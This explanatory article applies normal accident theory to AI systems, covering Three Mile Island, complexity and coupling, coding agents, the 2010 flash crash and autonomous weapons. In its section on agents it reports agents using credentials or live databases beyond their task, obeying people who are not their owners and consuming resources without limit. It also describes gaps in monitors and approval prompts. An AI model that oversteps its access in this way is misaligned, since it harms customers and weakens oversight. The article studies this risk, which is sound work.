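# Normal accident theory applied to AI laboratories and advanced AI systems

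## What does normal accident theory say?

Normal accident theory is a sociological account of why some technologies have serious accidents that no single broken part or careless person explains. The American sociologist Charles Perrow set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984), after studying the partial meltdown of a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. He argued that such accidents are unavoidable in the long run when a system meets two conditions: its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and people have little time or room to stop a failure once it starts to spread. Perrow wrote about reactors, chemical plants, aircraft and ships. Since the 2010s, other researchers have applied his argument to artificial intelligence, meaning both AI systems and the companies that build them. They have often failed to separate three claims: that AI meets both conditions,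 that an accident is therefore inevitable, and that little can be done about it.

Perrow was a specialist in organisations who had never thought about industrial accidents until a government commission asked him to help with its inquiry into Three Mile Island, according to IEEE Spectrum's *A Career That's No Accident*. His analysis of that accident already contains most of the theory.

### Three Mile Island

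A reactor of this type has two loops of water. The first runs under high pressure through the core and picks up its heat. The second takes heat from the first and boils, and the steam drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the second loop stopped, probably because a faulty valve had let some water into the air lines that controlled a purifying unit. The turbine shut down, the first loop heated up, and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let off steam. Eight seconds after the pumps stopped, control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. Up to this point the plant had worked as its designers intended, although radioactive material in the core still gave off heat that the water had to carry away.

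The relief valve should have closed again after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and a light in the control room led the operators to think it had shut. Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) explains why the light misled them. The same valve had failed once before at this unit, and the plant had then installed an indicator that showed only whether a signal had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had moved. Meanwhile, emergency pumps had started up to replace the missing water in the second loop. An operator saw that they were running, but they were pumping against closed valves, which maintenance staff had most likely left shut after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag hung over one of the two lights that would have shown the valves were closed, and eight minutes passed before anyone noticed that they were.

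Cooling water was now escaping from the core's loop through the relief valve, and two minutes into the accident high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically to replace it. Within a few minutes the operators had shut down one pump and reduced the other to a trickle. This was the critical mistake, and they made it because of the readings they had. The reactor vessel had no water-level gauge because it was always full in normal running, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator. The operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the loop. That level was rising because steam bubbles forming in the core were pushing water out of it into the tank, but the operators took the rise to mean that the loop had plenty of water. They had been trained never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because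 they would then lose control of the pressure and might damage the system. They therefore cut the flow from the pumps, and the core began to run dry.

Each clue had an innocent explanation. The drain pipe below the relief valve was far too hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was usually hot. More than a hundred alarms went off in the first minutes, too many to be useful. When the main coolant pumps began to shake because they were pumping steam along with water, the operators turned those off as well. Somebody closed a backup valve at 6:22 a.m., two hours and twenty-two minutes after the relief valve opened. Witnesses later disagreed about whose idea it was. Over half the core melted. The containment held, and the NRC puts the average extra dose to some two million people in the area at about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

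### What Perrow made of it

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found fault with equipment and training in its *Report*, but concluded that the operators' actions had turned what should have been a minor incident into the accident. Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, went further and blamed the operators for failing to follow procedures after a single valve failed. Perrow rejected both explanations. *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on the later debate, sums up his view by quoting his book's claim that "the system caused the accident, not the operators."

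Perrow defends the operators by pointing to what anyone could have known at the time. They had to decide about the injection pumps before they could tell whether there was a leak, or what kind. Some of the manufacturer's experts shared their fear of overfilling the pressuriser. After the accident, the manufacturer told plants to keep the injection running. Perrow reports that this advice proved dangerous when another plant followed it a few months later, and that the instructions were then changed back to something close to the originals. He called such mistakes "retrospective errors", because a decision becomes an error only once somebody has worked out the logic of the accident.

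The earlier warnings are harder to reconcile with Perrow's 1981 claim that the accident at Three Mile Island was not preventable. In September 1977 the same valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the injection. That reactor was running at only nine per cent of capacity, and they found the fault before it did any damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, the manufacturer, then wrote a memo warning against exactly this response. The memo circulated within the company for nineteen months and reached the plants only after Three Mile Island. A second engineer, at another utility, had also described the whole sequence in writing. Perrow replied that warnings are always plentiful (utilities were sending the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year) and that only hindsight picks out the one that mattered. This is a good defence of the four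 men in the control room, but a weaker defence of the manufacturer, which had the right memo in its files.

Perrow drew a general way of classifying accidents from the case. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, he counts four failures at Three Mile Island. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The staff could easily have handled any one of them if it had happened by itself. A normal accident, or system accident, is one in which several failures interact in ways that designers and operators did not foresee and could not follow at the time. The failures can arise in the design, equipment, procedures, operators, supplies or surroundings, and it hardly matters which came first.

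*Anatomy of a Disaster* (Downer, 2010) explains why such unlikely combinations occur. Every large plant has small faults, such as stuck valves, blown fuses and hidden warning lights, and engineers rightly treat each as harmless. Any particular set of faults is very unlikely to occur together, but a system with millions of parts has billions of possible sets, so some billion-to-one coincidence becomes close to certain. Staff at Three Mile Island testified that the plant had one or two thousand valves. A thousand valves make 499,500 pairs, not counting triples or combinations with pumps, gauges and people. Nobody can test all of these combinations or train for them, and the industry did not try. Operators practised on accidents that the designers had anticipated, which generally had one main cause.

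### Complexity and coupling

Perrow opened the book with an example that Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* retells. You have a job interview, but the coffee pot cracks, and now late and hurrying, you lock yourself out without your car keys. You have lent out the spare key. Your neighbour would drive you, but his car has a dead generator, and the buses are on strike. Each mishap is trivial and each had a backup. You miss the interview because things with no apparent connection, such as a coffee pot and a borrowed key, turned out to be linked that morning.

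Perrow uses *interactive complexity* to mean the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in unplanned, unfamiliar or invisible ways. Its opposite is linear interaction, in which one step leads to the next in an expected order, or at least visibly. If a crane drops its load on a boiler, for example, what happens next is easy to understand. The 1999 edition of Perrow's *Normal Accidents* gives an example of a complex interaction. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis* grazed a sunken wreck in the Mississippi, which opened a gash where a tank met the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, warmed up and became runnier, then leaked past the packing round a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and exploded. The designers had not connected the cargo to the engines, but the two were close enough for leaking oil to link them.

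Besides physical closeness, the features Perrow associated with complex systems include parts that serve more than one function or share a dependency, so that one fault disables several things at once; feedback loops; controls that affect one another; instruments that indicate a condition indirectly, as the valve light did; and processes that people know how to run without fully understanding them. He thought this limited understanding was more typical of industries that transform materials, such as chemicals and nuclear power, than of those that assemble parts. A sophisticated system need not be complex in his sense. Building a fighter aircraft is difficult but largely linear, whereas a university is complex despite having very little machinery. Complexity is also a matter of degree, since the great majority of interactions are linear even in the most complex system.

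The interview also illustrates the other property, *tight coupling*, which is the absence of slack between parts, so that a change in one quickly and directly changes another. Slack is the spare time, spare resources or alternative routes that let people stop a failure from spreading. The interview was at a fixed hour. If you had been invited to drop in some time that week, you could still have made it after the same mishaps. In a tightly coupled system, processes cannot wait, steps must happen in one order, and there is only one way to reach the goal. Designers have to build in any buffer or substitute, because there will be no chance to improvise one. Loosely coupled systems have many substitutes that nobody planned.

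Engineers can choose, at least in part, how tightly a system is coupled. The steam generators in a Babcock & Wilcox reactor could boil dry within two or three minutes of losing their water supply, compared with 15 or 30 minutes in rival designs. The tighter design was commercially attractive because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped, but it gave operators less time to work out what was wrong. In the 1981 article Perrow still used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" almost as synonyms. By the time of the book he had separated the two concepts, which led to his best-known device, a chart of about two dozen kinds of system.

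Perrow's chart classifies systems by whether their interactions are linear or complex and whether their coupling is loose or tight. Nuclear plants are complex and tightly coupled. Universities are complex but loosely coupled. Odd things happen in them constantly, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. Rail transport is linear and tightly coupled, because a train cannot steer around an obstacle but what will happen when it reaches one is easy to predict. Perrow made the same point about dams, where a failure may be impossible to stop but still easy to understand. Most manufacturing is linear and loosely coupled, since a fault halfway down an assembly line does not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. Normal accidents should be expected only in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, because their failures are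 hard to understand and leave no time to work out what is happening.

A system's position on the chart can change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once controllers could keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes, and the jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow placed systems by judgement, not measurement. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a note in which he conceded that he might have inferred some positions from a rough idea of how often each system failed.

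### "Normal" does not mean frequent

Most accidents, even in dangerous industries, are what Perrow calls component failure accidents rather than normal accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail and the consequences follow an expected sequence. Perrow thinks people could prevent these accidents. They happen because managers push for output, investigators have an interest in blaming the lowest-ranking person available, and those who take the risk can leave the public to bear the consequences. A pure system accident can happen without any of these causes, in a plant where, as *Accidents, Normal* puts it, "no one did anything seriously wrong".

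Perrow applied the distinction strictly, though others have drawn the line elsewhere. The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the gas leak at Bhopal, the explosion at Chernobyl and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill all came after the first edition of his book, and many readers took them as confirmation of his theory. He counted none of them as a true system accident, because in each case designers, managers and workers had made large and avoidable mistakes.

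Perrow uses "normal" to describe where an accident comes from, not how often it happens. He compared normal accidents to death, which is normal for human beings although each of us dies only once. His view of their frequency seems to have shifted. In 1981 he called them "infrequent, but far from rare" and expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants within five years. In the book he called them "uncommon, even rare".

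A normal accident is also not necessarily a catastrophe. Three Mile Island was not one for anybody outside the plant. Bhopal led Perrow to add this point to the theory. The US government counted 17 chemical releases in the country over 20 years that could have killed thousands, as the Bhopal leak did, but none did. A release kills that many only if the wind blows the right way, people live close by, and nobody warns them. Disasters on that scale are rare for much the same reason that system accidents are, which is that many things have to happen at once.

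### Who should be in control?

Perrow argued that even a well-run organisation would struggle to manage a system of this kind, because the system needs both central and local control. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move fast, the response has to be immediate, and only people at the top can see the state of the whole system. Complexity requires local control, because when small failures combine in a way that no manual covers, the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening and need the freedom to act on it. A railway can be run from the centre and a university can leave most things to its departments, but a nuclear plant needs both arrangements at once. Perrow thought this difficult and "perhaps impossible" for one organisation to achieve. He found that, in practice, risky systems tended towards central control, which designers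 and managers also prefer. He saw no clear solution except massive redesign, with a correspondingly large loss of efficiency. Researchers who study high reliability organisations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents, dispute that conclusion.

Perrow's advice to governments depends on a system's catastrophic potential as well as its place on the chart. Catastrophic potential is the harm a system could do if it failed badly. An Ohio University *Book Review* of the first edition notes that he included harm to innocent bystanders and future generations as well as to operators and users. He argued that society should weigh that potential against what the technology provides and what else could provide it, and then abandon the technology, restrict it, or improve it by making its interactions more linear and its coupling looser. For nuclear power in 1981,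 he thought the answer was plain, because it supplied about 12 per cent of American electricity and other kinds of plant had more than twice that much spare capacity.

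## Why might AI systems be complex and tightly coupled?

In *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas (2018) argued that many uses of AI belong in the dangerous corner of Perrow's chart, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled, and that they may be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He was writing about narrow systems, such as trading algorithms, image classifiers and military software, and his claim covered the sensors, algorithms and human operators together. He also warned that familiar cases, such as factory robots and malfunctioning chatbots, give little idea of how a fault could spread through a network of opaque software.

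### Opacity and speed

Part of Maas's case for complexity applies to any large program. He cites an estimate of 15 to 50 errors per thousand lines of code, which would give a program of 100,000 lines between 1,500 and 5,000 errors, most of them presumably harmless on their own. Machine learning adds another difficulty. Training sets a neural network's internal numbers from examples, instead of engineers writing its rules, and engineers cannot tell directly from those numbers how the network will handle a new input. Testing doesn't fully solve this problem. Some networks' outputs are partly random, so the same test may pass one day and fail the next, and no simulated environment contains every situation that will arise in the real one.

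When such a system goes wrong, its operators may be unable to tell whether the cause was a faulty sensor, skewed training data, an input doctored by an attacker, or a virus. Maas calls this a common-mode failure, but Perrow used the term more narrowly, for the failure of several parts at once because they share a cause or a dependency. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of automation and nuclear risk, reports a clearer example from ordinary software. In 2007, eight F-22 fighter jets crossed the international date line and lost their navigation, their fuel subsystems and some of their communications because of a single software malfunction.

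Opacity makes an AI system interactively complex only when the model has enough connections to other components for a strange output to affect them in unexpected ways. Perrow counted processes that people run without fully understanding among the marks of a complex system, and an opaque part makes an odd interaction much harder to follow once it has started. But a spam filter that nobody understands can still fail linearly, by putting a good message in the wrong folder, where it stays until somebody looks.

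Maas argues that for some AI applications, it may be unclear what a near miss would look like. An engineer could recognise the stuck valve at Davis-Besse as a warning, but a classifier that barely reached the right answer may give the same output as one that reached it by a wide margin. Operators therefore get few warnings, and they can infer little from a good record about how badly the system might eventually fail.

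This worry is less pressing for AI agents, which use tools to pursue a task over many steps and can leave a record of their commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an internal log of mishaps with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. In one, the agent tried to change the structure of a live database, which any engineer would recognise as a near miss. However, the log can contain only the mishaps that somebody noticed.

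Maas's main reason for considering AI systems tightly coupled was their speed. Financial markets, computer networks and battlefields all reward fast action, and software acts in them faster than reactors or aircraft did. People may struggle to detect an error and then have no time to stop it. He therefore doubted the value of a human "on the loop", who watches an automatic system and steps in when needed rather than approving each action beforehand. The operators at Three Mile Island had minutes to decide about the injection pumps, which was too little time.

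*A Stable Nuclear Future?* treats speed and tight coupling as two separate effects of automation. A program that produces a thousand recommendations a second is loosely coupled if they wait in a queue for a clerk, but becomes tightly coupled if they take effect directly. Maas described settings in which competition tends to remove people like the clerk from the process, and he expected the organisations' incentives to make this worse.

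### Four properties instead of two

In *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) shared this view of complexity but not of coupling. Their main example was machine translation. An early translation program worked in stages. One stage labelled each word as a noun, a verb and so on, another found equivalents in the target language, and a third supplied the right word endings. Each stage needed its own checks, which could flag an error before it reached the next stage. In a modern "end-to-end" system, one neural network takes in the original sentence and puts out the translation, with no intermediate stage to check.

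The change resembles a move from an assembly line to a chemical process, and Perrow thought limited understanding was more typical of chemical processes. Operators of the new system have nothing to read between input and output, although its smaller number of separate parts might suggest fewer interactions. This lack of visibility is stronger evidence of complexity than the 175 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) of the language model GPT-3, which the essay also cites, because the number of parts is a poor guide to interactive complexity, as Perrow's example of the fighter aircraft showed.

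Bianchi and colleagues add availability and incompleteness to complexity and coupling, and call the result the ACCI framework. Availability is how easily people can obtain the technology. Few organisations can build a reactor or a dam, but anyone can download the code for many language models and run it, if slowly, on common hardware. Possible points of failure are therefore spread around the world, and many more groups have to handle the technology safely.

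Incompleteness means that AI models work only up to a certain level of performance. People expect a nuclear plant to work under normal conditions, and they would hesitate over one that worked correctly 80 per cent of the time. Bianchi and colleagues credit part of this argument to Alan Chan's workshop paper *Loss of control* (2021), which had already applied Perrow's framework to AI. Chan pointed out that models often perform poorly on data unlike their training data, which can have unwanted consequences in real-world use. Models can also be incomplete because deliberate attacks can trick them or because their training data represents some groups poorly.

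Incompleteness concerns how reliable one component is, and availability increases the number of places where that component can fail. Neither addition describes how parts interact, so taken alone, both would suggest more component failure accidents. They matter to Perrow's argument indirectly, because a normal accident requires several small failures to coincide, and unreliable parts in many places produce more of these failures.

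The two papers differ most clearly over whether AI was already tightly coupled when they were written. Maas held in 2018 that many applications were. Bianchi and colleagues wrote that AI models were "not tightly coupled", because few systems fed the output of one model into another. On their version of Perrow's chart, they placed the AI of the day with universities, among the complex but loosely coupled systems, and future models with nuclear plants. Their example of a future system was a language model connected to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car.

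Much of this disagreement depends on what counts as a part. Bianchi and colleagues count models when they call current AI loosely coupled, while Maas counts everything that the output touches. Maas's approach is closer to that of Perrow, who counted valves, maintenance tags and people as parts. It is also closer to that of *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021), which looks for risk in the properties of the system around an accident. Bianchi and colleagues take the broader approach themselves in their case studies, where they describe voice assistants as tightly coupled to credit cards and outside services because children had used Amazon's Alexa to order toys without their parents' knowledge.

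Even on the wider count, they were probably right about most AI of the early 2020s. People can usually return an unwanted toy. Maas's tightly coupled cases were real but specialised, and most people encountered AI through translations they read or recommendations they could ignore.

### What agents have changed

Bianchi and colleagues also wrote that AI systems could not yet take on tasks they had not been designed for. That is no longer a good description. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the usual kind of agent as a language model inside two layers of software, a harness and a scaffold. Together these let the model work in a loop, and the scaffold gives it access to tools and services, sometimes including the screens and menus a person would use. The model can now send an email or run a program itself, as well as produce text for someone to read.

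In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), researchers gave AI agents on an isolated server email accounts, persistent storage, a private chat server and access to system tools, then invited people to probe them for weaknesses. Across eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, which led to unintended access, and some consumed computing resources without limit. Because the participants were trying to cause failures, the study does not measure how often they happen in ordinary use. It does show that a few everyday tools can connect a model to the rest of a computer system in many ways.

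Permissions are the main source of slack in this arrangement. By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic, users accept 93 per cent of these requests, and over time many stop paying close attention to what they approve. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high acceptance rate is not worrying in itself, but a pause provides useful slack only if the user considers the request. Auto mode, the company's alternative, uses a second model to judge the riskier actions in place of the user. In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what users wanted, it let 17 per cent through. Anthropic calls this a substantial improvement on having no checks, but arguably a step back for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully.

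Users have also been giving agents more autonomy. Anthropic measured this among its own customers and staff in a study republished by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. According to a summary of the study on jc-aiwiki, new users let the agent run without approving each step in about 20 per cent of their sessions, while users with 750 or more sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked wrong. They had moved from approving actions to supervising them, the arrangement that Maas thought would fail when events moved too fast.

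Most of this work runs only briefly before somebody checks it. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the longest stretches (those at the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. According to jc-aiwiki, this rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Users seem to have been giving existing models more of the autonomy they could already handle, so agents can become more tightly coupled to the systems around them when users change their habits, even without new technology.

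Anthropic compared its run lengths with an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR found that the model Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic took its shorter run lengths as a sign that people were using agents well below their capacity. But METR's figure is the time a human would need, and an agent may do the same work much faster. A 45-minute run can therefore contain far more unreviewed change than its length suggests.

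### A coding agent with access to a live service

Suppose a small company sells theatre tickets through a website and uses a coding agent to maintain it. The agent consists of a model, the software that runs it in a loop, and tools for editing files and issuing commands. Around it are the website's code, an automatic test suite, a test database, the live database, some stored passwords, a monitoring program, the developers and the customers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) draws a similar system boundary for a coding agent inside a frontier laboratory, one of the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. It includes the developers, the monitoring, the company's policies and the process that decides which code goes live, because interactions among these can create a hazard even when none of them has failed.

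A developer asks the agent to fix a test that fails because the new code expects a column named "email_address", while the column in the database is still named "email". The agent tries to log in to the test database, but its password expired over the weekend. It searches the configuration files and finds another password that works. A colleague left this password in a file with "test" in its name after an urgent repair, but it opens the live database. The agent renames the column, the test passes, and the agent reports that the job is done.

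The public website is still running last week's code, which looks for the old column name. It charges each customer's card before looking up the email address, so customers pay, see an error and try again. The engineer on duty notices the errors and remembers that another team released new payment code that morning. She sensibly reverses that release, but the errors continue because the payment code didn't cause them. Meanwhile, the developer whose change caused the errors has a passing test and no reason to connect the change with payments.

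The company has slack at some of these links and none at others.

| Link | Slack | How it can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| Agent to code | Edits wait in a separate copy, where a developer can read and undo them | The agent produces more changes than anyone can read |
| Agent to commands | A request for approval holds up each risky command | The developer approves by habit or turns the requests off |
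| Agent to live database | A separate test database absorbs mistakes | A stored password leads to the wrong database |
| Live database to customers | None, because the website uses every change at once | |
| Monitoring to engineer | An alert allows her to shut the site down | The alert comes late or suggests the wrong cause |

The case is invented, but several of its elements are real. Anthropic's log includes an agent that began searching for other credentials after a login error, as well as the attempted change to a live database. Anthropic also says an agent may do damage because it treats a shared resource as if it were only for testing. The log is not evidence that such events combine into normal accidents. Anthropic attributes the mishaps it names to a single cause, which is that the model took more initiative than the user wanted. Harmful results, such as a deleted branch of code,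 followed directly from the agent's command. These mishaps are closer to what Perrow calls component failures.

Delay can also make a good safeguard useless. Carlucci and colleagues reconstructed their laboratory from public documents, and one weakness they identify is a 30-minute monitoring delay, which is long compared with how fast agents act. If the ticket company's monitoring had the same delay, a median-length agent run would have ended more than 29 minutes before anyone saw a warning. Carlucci and colleagues also say that code review examines changes one at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of many acceptable changes. Their analysis is exploratory and does not describe an actual company.

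### How much slack is left?

Many uses of AI are less tightly coupled than the ticket website. Maas made an exception for systems whose output does not quickly lead to an irreversible physical result. For example, courts use algorithms to inform sentencing. Biased training data is a serious problem there, but courts move slowly enough for someone to notice an error or test a batch of decisions for suspicious patterns. Human involvement is already part of how such institutions work, so keeping it does not require sacrificing performance.

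Figures from Anthropic's study support the same reply for agents. The software company Cosmic reports that 80 per cent of the tool actions in the study came from agents with at least one safeguard, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. About half of the actions were in software development, where developers routinely keep earlier versions of their code and can return to them. They can also stop an agent in the middle of a task, whereas the core at Three Mile Island kept giving off heat after the chain reaction ended.

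This is good evidence that most agent actions are loosely coupled to their consequences, but it takes only a few tightly coupled ones to cause an accident. At the average rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day would take eight irreversible ones. Most of those would be harmless, since they include actions like sending a message to somebody outside the company. Reversible actions can also have irreversible effects, which is a harder problem. The ticket company can rename its column in seconds, but by then it has already double-charged its customers.

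Slow institutions do not always catch errors either. Bianchi and colleagues mention a man who got into trouble because a translation system turned "good morning" into "attack them", and an applicant in India who starved after an automated system refused him food rations. In both cases one wrong output led to harm by a short and understandable route, so these were not normal accidents. But there was time to check, and nobody used it to prevent the harm.

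Perrow associated loose coupling with substitutes that people can improvise, but version control and backups are buffers that engineers planned. They work well for the failures the engineers had in mind, but version control can't undo a change made directly to a database. A cruder substitute, such as box-office staff who can take phone bookings while the website is down, would protect the ticket company better.

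Maas noted that AI has an advantage over a reactor because its owners can rearrange it much more easily. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that a car with a built-in language model should show a confirmation screen before it acts, which would loosen the coupling but add a delay of a few seconds. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists broader measures, including limits on AI's autonomy, its speed and how far it enters important social functions. Such changes can also be easily undone. The ticket company could remove the stray password in a minute, but a colleague making another urgent repair could put it back just as quickly.

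## Can separate AI systems cause accidents by interacting?

Automated systems with different owners can cause an accident together even when each one works as its owner intended. The best-known case is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. The trading programs involved followed fairly simple rules and predated the AI agents described above by years. Writers on autonomous weapons have since used the crash as a warning about machines that respond to one another faster than people can follow.

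### The flash crash

The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010), written by the staffs of the two federal agencies that regulate futures and shares. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes that account's sequence of events and adds its own analysis of the E-mini trading records.

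Prices had been volatile all day, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect against a fall in shares it already held. The program sold at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

This rule probably looked cautious, because a busy market can usually absorb more sales. However, volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts back and forth. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If volume rises eightfold, roughly as it did during the crash, the program sells 7,200. When buyers quickly resold contracts they had bought from the program, they raised the volume, so the program's earlier sales could make it sell faster.

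Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very fast and rarely holds anything for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between related markets. They bought the cheap futures and sold the corresponding shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. The firms trading in and out during the day had little capacity to absorb the sale. In the later journal version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that these firms never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

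The E-mini fell 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, outstanding buy orders had shrunk to under 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and the E-mini rose 6.4 per cent over the next 23 minutes.

The pause covered the futures but not the shares, and many individual shares kept falling. The drop had triggered stop-loss orders, standing instructions to sell once a price reaches a certain level. More than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier. According to Pengelly's *Preventing a repeat of the flash crash*, the Dow Jones index fell 998.5 points, or about 9 per cent, before rebounding. By 3:08 p.m. most prices were back to sensible levels.

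### Who or what caused it?

The regulators' account starts with the fund's sale, which makes the crash look partly like a component failure. Somebody set up a program badly, it sold too fast, and the price fell. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, notes that the fund could have made the program take price and time into account. He could not tell whether the fund failed to do so because of poor training, confusing software or a simple mistake.

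Other explanations followed. In April 2015 American prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using high-frequency algorithms to manipulate the market. The head of enforcement at the CFTC, the futures regulator, said he was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that had contributed to the crash. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program had never submitted orders that would execute immediately at the going price, but Kirilenko and colleagues report that Menkveld and Yueshen later found that about half of its orders were of this kind. Easley and colleagues found abnormal trading in the hours before the fund started selling.

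The public mostly blamed high-frequency traders. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these firms had not caused the crash but had made it worse. When a price was about to drop, their programs took the last few offers to buy at the old price before slower traders could reach them. On a calm day, this speeds up a price change by a few milliseconds and does little harm. In the journal version, Kirilenko and colleagues add that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern while prices fell, but slower market makers did.

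This is good evidence for a system accident, because it suggests that ordinary behaviour became harmful when the programs around it changed what they were doing. But the crash was not a pure case by Perrow's standard, which requires that nobody did anything seriously wrong. Market manipulation and a $4 billion sale with no price limit are both serious, though neither explains by itself why a sale of index futures led to absurd prices for hundreds of separate shares. Chilton (2010), then a CFTC commissioner, took a similar view in *Crash Cart*. He saw "no one culprit" and described how arbitrageurs had spread the disruption from one market to others within minutes.

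### What did the pause achieve?

The exchange's safeguard is triggered when a run of stop orders would push the price beyond a fixed range. For the E-mini, the range was six index points, roughly half a per cent. While the safeguard is on, traders can place, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through. An auction then sets a new opening price, as at the start of the day.

CME Group's *Statement on the Joint CFTC/SEC Report Regarding the Events of May 6* (2010) credits the pause for the recovery. CME Group runs the exchange, so it had an interest in saying this. But in slides for a meeting later that May, CFTC and SEC (2010) also dated the start of the rebound to the pause, and Kirilenko and colleagues recommended using such pauses more widely. One event can't prove that prices would otherwise have kept falling, but with so few buyers left it seems likely.

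The five-second pause was too short for anyone to work out what had gone wrong, but it gave buyers time to place orders and stopped sellers from racing one another. A pause can work without a diagnosis when the problem is how participants are reacting to each other, because it interrupts those reactions. It would not have helped at Three Mile Island, where the valve would still have been stuck five seconds later.

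Regulators then added pauses elsewhere. Within two weeks of the crash, the SEC, which regulates the stock market, proposed circuit breakers that would halt trading in any share that moved 10 per cent in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) describes rules that are more closely linked across markets. Options exchanges typically stop trading when the whole stock market does, and some index futures have successive limits at falls of 7, 13 and 20 per cent.

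Smaller flash crashes continued. Scharre reports that a handful of circuit breakers tripped on an average trading day, and more than 1,000 on one day in August 2015. The breakers evidently limit how far prices can fall before people or other programs respond, but they don't prevent the interactions that start a fall.

### From flash crash to flash war

John Borrie, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), introduced catastrophic accidents in complex systems to the debate on autonomous weapons in an October 2014 conference talk. Diplomats had mostly been discussing who would be responsible when a machine chose the target. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents* (2016) acknowledges the importance of that question but focuses on the potential for accidents. Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, cited Borrie's talk alongside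 Perrow's book and developed the argument in detail.

Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a person approving each target. He measures its danger by the damage it could do before somebody corrects it, which depends on the weapon's task and how long the correction takes. If a weapon waits for approval, its operator can stop after one mistaken attack. An autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Other weapons of the same type might have the same fault, so many could fail at once.

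His evidence includes two accidents with the American Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the second, a Patriot battery falsely detected an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, perhaps from an unusual arrangement of radars. The operators made the battery ready. They did not realise, or had forgotten, that in its automatic mode this amounted to an order to fire. The battery launched a missile, which hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

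The two Patriot accidents were among the system's 11 engagements in the war. They were still rare compared with the chances for a mistake, because friendly aircraft may have come into view of Patriot batteries millions of times. A weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking a friendly aircraft at each encounter might pass its tests, yet it would make about 100 such attacks in a million encounters.

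The systems in the Patriot case were all on the same side, and Scharre thought opposing systems would be harder to manage. Rival militaries don't share their software, so nobody can test the two sides' weapons together in advance. Each side also tries to deceive the other's machines and has little time to check what it sees. A patrol drone might mistake a change of course by the other side for an attack and fire, the other side's defences might fire back, and each response would then confirm the other side's fears. In Foreign Policy (2018) Scharre called this a "flash war" and pointed out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. No third party can make two armies stop in the way an exchange can halt trading for everyone.

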